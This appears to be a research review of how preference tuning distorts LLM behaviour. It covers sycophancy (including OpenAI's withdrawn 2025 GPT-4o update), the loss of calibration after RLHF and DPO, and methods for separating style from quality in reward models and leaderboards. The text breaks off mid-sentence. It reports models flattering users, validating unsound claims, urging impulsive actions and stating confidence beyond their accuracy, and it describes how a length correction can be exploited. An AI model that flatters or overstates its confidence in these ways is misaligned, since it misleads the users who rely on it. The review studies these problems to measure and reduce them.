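Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, but older studies often didn't distinguish the two. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. They measured how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

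| Dataset | All claims | Sound factual claims | Unsound claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore reasonable. The 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena are worrying, since voters there judge answers to their own claims. In the Community Alignment data, annotators from five countries slightly preferred answers that resisted such claims. The datasets also contain different questions, so the voters' role may not fully explain the difference.

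A reward can encourage sycophancy without any human votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate [users'] views". For each value, the team trained one small Llama model to follow the rules and another to follow the opposite rules. On average, the models trained on the original rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rules. The gap had been only 0.3 points early in training. The team had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

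### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

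The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that users sometimes favor more agreeable answers. It believed that the new reward and other changes, including ones to memory and training data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

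OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user feedback. That feedback was poor evidence of safety, because a model trained to earn users' approval should do well in a trial that measures approval.

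This is the clearest case of user feedback contributing to sycophancy in a widely used product. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish results for a version without the thumbs-up reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Newer models differ widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% across models. On average, it was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it.

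Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of sycophancy in every model, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. Each model's training was the same with and without the profile, so preference tuning can't fully explain how sycophantic a chatbot is in use.

Longer conversations can show whether a model stays kind without giving way. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user press eight widely used models over five messages. In one illustration, a team lead is frustrated about a missed deadline and insists, without evidence, that a colleague caused it deliberately. A good reply acknowledges the frustration but says the missed deadline alone doesn't prove intent. An LLM judge scored sycophancy and emotional support separately, so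 a model couldn't do well on both scores by resisting the claim coldly.

The models tended to yield under sustained pressure. When told to prioritise accuracy, they overcorrected and became cold or dismissive. The researchers deliberately kept scenarios that another model had failed, so the test doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

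## Does the model's confidence still track its accuracy?

A tuned model's confidence usually tracks its accuracy less well than its base model's did. It gives high probabilities to more wrong answers, and in some model families it repeats its mistakes so consistently that asking again does little to expose them. Preference tuning is one cause, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the chat format also contribute. The evidence is more mixed for the confidence that models state in words or numbers.

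Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and it wrongly answers "Sydney". The model assigned that word a probability, perhaps 0.6, as it wrote it. If the user asked ten times in new conversations, the answer might be Sydney in six of them. If the user asked how sure the chatbot was, it might reply "95%". The first two measures of confidence agree, but the third, which is the only one most users see, is far higher.

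### How to measure it

Researchers check calibration by grouping a model's answers by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. The example below uses an invented model that answered 100 questions.

| Average confidence | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

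The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions:

0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 10.5 points, or 0.105

A calibration curve plots the same figures, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, but this model's curve falls below it as confidence rises.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help readers spot mistakes. A model that gave 73% confidence on every question and got 73 of the 100 right would have no calibration error, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.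 Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The model in the table scores about 0.60.

### The probabilities of words

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which showed calibration curves for multiple-choice questions before and after post-training (all training after the base model). The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training but not after. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that tuning can harm calibration even when accuracy improves. The curves cover post-training as a whole, so they can't show how much of the harm came from RLHF.

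Some tuned models are much better calibrated than others. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time on answers with similar probabilities.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why base models are well calibrated. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time. It would predict text better if it lowered those probabilities, so ordinary training should correct the error, provided the model can tell in advance how likely it is to give each answer.

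Preference tuning has no such correction. Suppose a model splits its probability 60 to 40 between two answers, and the more likely one is right in 60% of such cases. If the reward model scores that answer 0.3 points higher, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the answer's odds by about 20. Its probability rises to 97%, but the answer is still right only 60% of the time.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared the training methods on the same data, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. The preference pairs matched correct answers with random wrong labels or blank replies, so human taste can't explain the result.

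#### What happens at each stage

*The Alignment Paradox* compared base and tuned versions of five open models on 22,267 short factual questions. It counted an answer as confident if the average probability of its words was at least 0.95. For a well-calibrated model, fewer than 5% of these answers should be wrong. The counts give error rates of 3% to 4% for the base models and 11% to 26% for the tuned ones.

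The same test on Tülu 3 shows how this changed during training.

| Stage | Questions answered confidently | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 63 | 4% |
| SFT | 14.4% | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 24.1% | 621 | 12% |
| RLVR | 28.5% | 852 | 13% |

DPO clearly added to the overconfidence, but SFT had already doubled the error rate among confident answers. More preference tuning can make the problem worse. Training a Mistral model on preference pairs for eight passes instead of one raised confident errors from 1,630 to 2,409 and lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 43.8%. The researchers point out that DPO always rewards widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, however wide it already is. Even when the model can't distinguish the true answer from the false one, it can widen the gap by becoming more confident.

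The chat format also contributes to confident errors. When the researchers removed the chat markers from the prompt, three tuned models made 47% to 83% fewer of these errors, though still at least four times as many as their base models. *The Alignment Paradox* attributes most of the increase after tuning to changes in the models themselves, but by these counts that is true only of Mistral, and only barely. Its tables are also inconsistent about whether tuning raised or lowered accuracy, so the exact figures need caution, but every comparison between a base model and its finished version shows more confident errors after tuning.

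For models that reason before answering, how well confidence tracks accuracy also depends on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning had poorly calibrated confidence before it began to reason, but that after reasoning, its confidence separated right from wrong answers better than that of models trained by the other methods.

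### Agreement among repeated answers

People without access to a model's probabilities can still ask a question several times. Researchers group the answers by meaning and calculate how widely they are spread. If a share pₖ of the answers falls into group k, the spread is

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy of ten answers is ln 2, or about 0.69, if they split evenly between two groups, and zero if they all fall in one group, whether they are right or wrong.

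In base models, agreement among repeated answers to the same question is a good guide to accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that when about 70% of a base model's answers agreed, the majority answer was right about 70% of the time. This was true of both one-word and one-sentence answers, but tuned versions didn't reliably show the same match. Base models also lost it when they reasoned before answering, so tuning isn't the only thing that can disrupt it.

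In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) studied what happens when a tuned model gives the same answer every time. Liu asked a tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model each of the 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of letters. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group.

Liu then compared semantic entropy with word-level entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next words. The table gives the AUROC of each for detecting wrong answers.

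| Questions | Spread of ten answers | Word-level entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All answers in one group (40%) | 0.500 | 0.603 |
| Answers in several groups (60%) | 0.572 | 0.587 |

The 0.500 follows from the arithmetic, because every question in that row has a spread of zero. Word-level entropy still gave a weak signal, about as good as the invented model's in the first table. But neither measure did well even when the answers varied, so the lack of variety is only part of the problem. TruthfulQA is a hard case, because a model may repeat popular misconceptions with high confidence. Liu also used a small language model to grade the answers, and its grades matched a check against the reference answers only 77% of the time.

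On grade-school math problems, word-level entropy reached an AUROC of 0.724. Discarding the less certain half of the answers raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Treating longer answers as more doubtful worked better on these problems, with an AUROC of 0.849.

#### Did preference tuning cause the repetition?

Liu compared training stages on 200 of the TruthfulQA questions, again with ten answers to each.

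| Model | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0% | 9.46 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0% | 9.02 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Tuning had a large effect on Qwen3, but its developers haven't released a version from after SFT alone, so Liu couldn't tell which stage was responsible. Liu blames DPO, mainly because of the Mistral results. These are weak evidence, since 1.5% and 4.0% of 200 questions are only three and eight questions. The average number of groups fell by about 0.6 at each stage, which suggests that SFT and DPO mattered about equally. In Tülu 3, the number of groups rose slightly after SFT. The effect depends on the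 training recipe, as does the loss of variety in Olmo 3.

Tülu 3 also shows that the signals can give conflicting results. It gave more and more confident errors on short factual questions as training went on, yet its TruthfulQA answers stayed varied. The two tests used different questions and different measures. A measure that groups answers by shared letters may count two wordings of the same mistake as different answers.

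Liu's figures depend heavily on the grouping method. Across all 790 questions, an embedding model put all the answers to a question in one group 79% of the time, compared with 40% when grouping by shared letters. On the 200-question subset, grouping by shared letters gave 28.5%, while language models that checked whether two answers implied each other gave only 6% to 9%. In a separate test, two embedding models found high rates of repetition, but their group counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated. This is at least as much a reason for doubt as the independent confirmation Liu takes it to be, because two good measures should mostly identify the same questions as repetitive.

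Answer length also matters. In a test of 50 questions, the share whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 32% with a 40-token limit to 8% with a 200-token limit. The 40% figure is therefore specific to one model, short answers and one way of grouping them.

The evidence is firmer for the broader finding that agreement becomes less informative after tuning. *The Alignment Paradox* reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones. When the researchers resampled the tuned models' confident errors, 68.4% of them persisted.

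### The confidence a model states

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering multiple-choice questions. The SFT models gave a range of scores, while versions tuned with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones.

To find out why, they added random confidence scores to answers and had reward models, including ArmoRM, compare them. When two answers differed only in their score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with high confidence (7 to 10) to the one with low confidence (0 to 3), whether the answer itself was good or bad. This fits other researchers' finding that reward models penalize hedging.

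Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO also made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. With Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell in nine of 12 tests. On grade-school math with written reasoning, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If a model always gives near-100% confidence, its calibration error is roughly its error rate, so it can seem better calibrated simply because it gets more answers right. The model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones hardly any better after PPO, with AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.52.

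Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared these three kinds of confidence in seven languages. They tested 23 base and tuned models on multiple-choice questions. Word probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten answers and then by hedges, which the team converted to probabilities using ratings from native speakers. Stated percentages were the worst calibrated. Models favored multiples of five and sometimes stated less than 25% confidence in a choice among four options, even though a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

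Tuning made word probabilities and repeated answers less well calibrated, but generally better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence became better calibrated, partly because base models are bad at following requests to state it. The study compares only base and finished models, so this improvement could come from SFT. English was the best calibrated language overall. With free-form answers, which are closer to ordinary chatbot use, word probabilities lost their advantage, with a calibration error of 0.54 compared with 0.49 for hedges.

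Other recent studies test only finished models, so they show how reliable stated confidence is but not how preference tuning changed it. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.33 on a test of humor in edited headlines and 0.62 on a test of emotion in text. Both tasks are subjective, so these errors may be larger than they would be on factual questions.

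Models can also choose the wrong words for a probability they already have. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about events such as floods and asked them to pick a description such as "likely" or "very unlikely". The models usually picked the same description each time, but they didn't reliably describe more probable events as more likely. They did worse when describing how uncertain a prediction was. Supplying the key statistics directly didn't solve the problem, so a poor choice of hedge doesn't always mean the model misjudged the odds.

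### Asking "are you sure?" or asking again

A chatbot's reply to "are you sure?" may depend more on how it reacts to a challenge than on whether its answer was right. *The Alignment Paradox* tested a similar follow-up, which told models to review their answer and correct it or say "I do not know" if they had any doubt. Llama 3 8B abandoned only 4.9% of its confident errors but 18.6% of its confident correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 98.1% of its confident correct answers. Models can also approve too many of their own answers. When Liu asked a model whether its TruthfulQA answers were true, it said yes to 89.7% of them, although only 41.9% were correct.

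*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes a related bias in which tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Users may therefore get a less biased check by pasting the answer into a new conversation as someone else's claim, though this won't supply knowledge the model lacks.

Asking the same question twice is most useful when the answers conflict. Suppose a chatbot gets 70 of 100 questions right and, when asked again, repeats 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Its two answers match on about 88 questions, and 76% of those answers are right, only slightly better than the original 70%. When the answers differ, the first is right only 28% of the time. If the chatbot repeated just 20% of its wrong answers, matching answers would be right 92% of the time.

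Rewording a question may be a better test of a model's uncertainty than repeating it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that a question's wording affected the answers of Llama 2's chat model more than those of its base model. Rewording can therefore reveal uncertainty that would not show up if the same question were asked ten times.

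## How can style be separated from quality in preference scores?

An answer can get a high preference score because it is good or because raters like its style. Researchers try to separate these effects by adjusting scores statistically, rewriting answers so that only one feature changes, or testing reward models on pairs in which the false answer has the more attractive style. These methods can correct misleading rankings, but each relies on assumptions that sometimes fail, and a corrected score still doesn't show that an answer is true.

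### Adjusting votes for length and layout

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry formula, but gives a score to each model instead of each answer. If β_A and β_B are the strengths of two models, then

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

In August 2024 the site introduced a version called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four terms to the formula:

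P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z compares the two answers on one feature: length in tokens, or the number of headings, lists or pieces of bold text. Each γ measures how strongly that feature affects votes. A logistic regression finds the values of β and γ that best predict the votes, and the ranking uses only the β values. The ranking therefore estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and layout.

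For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A 20-token difference gives z = 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only z = 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

Suppose models A and B meet 1,000 times, and one answer is always twice as long as the other.

| | Comparisons | Wins for A | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 528 | 66% |
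| B's answer is longer | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 608 | 61% |

Model A wins 66% of comparisons when its answer is longer and 40% when it is shorter. Its log-odds of winning are therefore ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66 and ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41. The midpoint, 0.13, is the difference in strength between the models, and length raises or lowers A's log-odds by 0.53. If both answers were the same length, A would win about 53% of comparisons, since σ(0.13) ≈ 0.53. Most of A's lead came from writing the longer answer 80% of the time.

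In the real ranking, style control moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. Length had a much larger effect than the three layout features.

A similar leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI showed the same pattern a year later. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

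Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. It also uses the same method to adjust for biases unrelated to style. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two that appeared when the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if their own company's model had written the earlier replies. In May 2026 Arena added a regression term for each bias.

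### What the regression can't separate

The votes in the example don't show why A's longer answers won. They may have been padded or included useful information, such as a warning that people with stomach ulcers should avoid ibuprofen. The regression gives 53% either way, so if the extra words were useful, the adjustment removed part of A's real advantage. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and give the example of written-out reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

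Scale AI's users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for loading time lowered the rank of models that reason before answering. But Scale AI also found that reasoning helped Claude models on harder questions, so this adjustment too may have removed some deserved credit.

Style control can also fail by leaving out a feature that affects votes. The first version ignored tone and emojis, so votes that a model won by being enthusiastic still counted toward its score. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added both features, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Flattery and familiar phrasing could still inflate a model's score to the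 extent that the controlled features don't capture them.

The regression also assumes that a style feature affects votes equally on every kind of question. In August 2025 Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

### Length control for an automatic judge

In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to a fixed set of instructions with those of a baseline model. In the version that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to correct, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. They fitted this formula to the judge's decisions:

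P(model beats baseline) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψh)

Here θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. Because tanh levels off, a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, h, which affects some models more than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the middle term and average the result over all instructions.

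They tested the correction by prompting models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Each cell shows the win rates with the concise, standard and detailed prompts.

| Model | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23% / 50% / 64% | 42% / 50% / 52% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9% / 16% / 24% | 18% / 25% / 30% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14% / 18% / 25% | 23% / 24% / 23% |

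The correction made the prompt matter much less, but Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher when asked for detailed answers than when asked for concise ones. Some of that gain may reflect better answers, since the prompt asked for more detail and not just more words.

Length control also reversed some rankings. A Mistral model tuned with DPO had outscored Claude 3 Opus, 34.9% to 29.0%, with answers nearly twice as long. After the correction, Claude 3 Opus led 40.4% to 30.0%.

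After the correction for length, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the corrected judge agrees better with people, but its ranking may still reflect style, because the arena hadn't yet introduced style control and its voters also favoured longer answers. Most likely, the correlation rose because GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, had favoured length even more than those voters did.

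Chatbot Arena's regression estimates one effect of length from all the models together, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect, φ, for each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* points out that separate estimates require both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. If a model's answers are always far longer than the baseline's, the formula has to extrapolate to estimate how the model would do at equal length.

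Dubois and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline answer and about as long. The shortened answers won only 3.7% of ordinary comparisons, but a simple version of the correction treated the losses as an effect of length and raised the figure to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced it only to 12.2%.

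### Rewriting an answer twice

Researchers can create pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, rather than adjusting for differences between existing answers. They might ask a language model to remove the lists from an answer and change nothing else, then measure how much the reward changes. But language models usually make other changes too. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typos as it rewrites, so the reward may rise for a reason unrelated to lists.

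Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting the answer twice. If the original has lists, the first rewrite removes them and the second puts them back. The estimated effect of lists is then

reward of the rewrite with lists − reward of the rewrite without lists

averaged over many answers. For originals without lists, the two steps happen in the opposite order. The originals' own rewards play no part. Both versions in each comparison have been through the rewriter, so both should have lost their typing errors.

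To check the method, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review begins with a vowel, and added typing errors to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes an opening vowel appear to lower the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across all the reviews, adding more errors made the single-rewrite estimate steadily worse, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

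The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, and that those changes affect the reward independently of the feature. For example, correcting a typo must raise the reward by as much in a list as in a paragraph.

#### How much length bias is left?

Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to several leading reward models and found a much weaker preference for length than a simple comparison of average rewards for long and short answers suggested. They conclude that much of the apparent length bias may come from the test data, in which longer answers also differ in other ways. One reward model, designed partly to correct an earlier model's length bias, had improved less than the simple comparison suggested and may have started to penalise complexity.

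Even a smaller bias can be wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewriting and still found that reward models often disagreed with people about length. The results also depend on whether the rewriter adds explanation or padding.

#### When the facts change too

Rewriting can also change what an answer claims. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o made a negative film review positive by changing "worst movie" to "best movie", but kept the reviewer's rating of 2 instead of 1. The new review contradicts itself, which might lower its score from a reward model.

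Changing an answer's length is especially risky. Someone shortening the ibuprofen answer might drop "most adults", and someone lengthening it might invent a reason why the two drugs work well together. Double rewriting wouldn't cancel these errors, because shortening tends to remove claims and lengthening tends to add them, which breaks the first assumption. Style features can also be hard to change one at a time. The title of *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) suggests that asking for brevity may also affect how expert an answer seems.

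Reber and colleagues judged the quality of rewrites by reading samples, because there is no standard answer to check a rewrite against. For factual questions, it would be safer to list the claims in both versions and discard any pair whose claims differ.

### Setting truth against style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether a reward model prefers a true answer to a false one with a more attractive style. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most pairs, so that a reward model couldn't succeed just by recognising the style of a stronger chatbot. For general questions, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and programming, the researchers sampled several attempts and kept a right one and a wrong one. A fourth group of questions tests whether the reward model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous and a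 helpful reply when a request only sounds dangerous. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful replies to the dangerous requests.

For example, a reward model scored answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. An answer that correctly said it illustrates quantum superposition scored 4.48, and the same answer with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" scored 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

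Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. In three of them the right answer has the richer style (easy), in three the styles match (normal), and in three the wrong answer has the richer style (hard). Guessing would score 50% on each. These are some of the results:

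| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average, 70.1%, but it did slightly worse than guessing on hard comparisons overall. On hard mathematics and programming pairs, it chose the right answer only 28.4% and 30.7% of the time, respectively. Without the safety questions, where it scored 95.7%, its average would be about 62%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the reward models developers use now.

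A reward model can score well on the hard comparisons and still be influenced by style. SOLAR had the highest hard score among the 20 best models, but it did worse when the right answer had the richer style, so it seems to have preferred plainer answers. A model that ignored style would score about the same in all three columns, so the gap between the easy and hard scores is more informative than either score alone.

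In RM-Bench's hard comparisons on general questions, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens, while the detailed wrong ones average more than 400. Someone who wanted a full explanation might reasonably prefer a long answer with one mistake. RM-Bench always ranks the correct answer higher, which makes sense for a test of factual judgement, but not every user would choose that way.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's RM-Bench score predicts how well chatbots trained with it perform. Across four reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the chatbots' performance in mathematics, programming and safety, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. With so few models, the result could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

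### Is a style-corrected score a measure of truth?

Another approach is to train a reward model to give separate scores for different qualities. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives one score for correctness and another for verbosity. When Liu and colleagues plotted these scores for the RM-Bench answers, the correctness score clearly separated the better answers from the worse ones only on the safety questions. In mathematics and programming, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. A score labelled "correctness" is still a prediction learned from ratings, and it can miss errors.

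Statistical adjustment has the same limit. Suppose voters compare the true, plain answer about ibuprofen with a false one of the same length and layout that tells them to wait six hours between the two drugs. Every z is zero, so if most voters believe the false answer, it wins with or without style control. LLM judges don't necessarily solve this problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models had been trained.

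A reward model that passes all these tests may still cause problems once a developer trains a chatbot on it, because the chatbot will start to write answers unlike those in the tests. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias, shifted it to another feature or overcorrected, even if testers know the true quality of every answer. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out the last two possibilities. They recommend optimising at least two different chatbots against the corrected reward, then measuring how the length, confidence, sycophancy and factual accuracy of their answers change.

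## Which tests can tell distorted style from errors of fact?

No single test can tell distorted style from errors of fact. Factual benchmarks check an answer's claims and largely ignore its style, but they can miss vague answers, hedging in the wrong places and advice that doesn't suit the asker. Researchers can look for these problems by adding tests that change one thing at a time, such as the preference labels, how polished an answer is or the asker's circumstances.

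### Short questions with known answers

The simplest way to keep style out of a factual score is to ask questions that each have one short answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA contains 4,326 such questions. According to *HalluLens* (2025), each must be hard for leading models and have a single answer that is supported by evidence and won't change over time. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, reports that GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. Older sets such as TriviaQA had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models.

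A language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It checks only whether the reply gives the right piece of information, so bullet points, a friendly tone and any other claims shouldn't affect the mark. A chatbot that is asked for Australia's capital, answers "Canberra" and then invents a date for the city's founding can still be marked correct.

Google has since corrected the test, because the original contained wrong reference answers and favoured some topics. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) keeps 1,000 of the questions. Google's FACTS benchmark includes a set of questions that many users have shown an interest in. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that Wikipedia must support every answer in this set, so the facts were probably in the models' training data.

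Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More recent scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%.

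Models have improved quickly. When the benchmark first appeared, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since made the benchmark harder by removing questions that had become too easy.

The same benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Fable 5.2 has the best net score, but its hallucination rate is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer, and a model of that size can't answer many.

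None of these figures estimates how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. SimpleQA consists of questions chosen because they were difficult for GPT-4, and FACTS also includes only questions that remained hard for models.

### How scoring rewards guessing

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a chance p of answering a question correctly will score p on average by answering it. Guessing therefore raises the model's expected score whenever p is above zero.

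Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that benchmark scoring helps to explain why chatbots still state falsehoods confidently after training. Developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers out of 10. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors but only 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user, so a fluent mistake may score higher than "I don't know".

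The remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the average score for answering is

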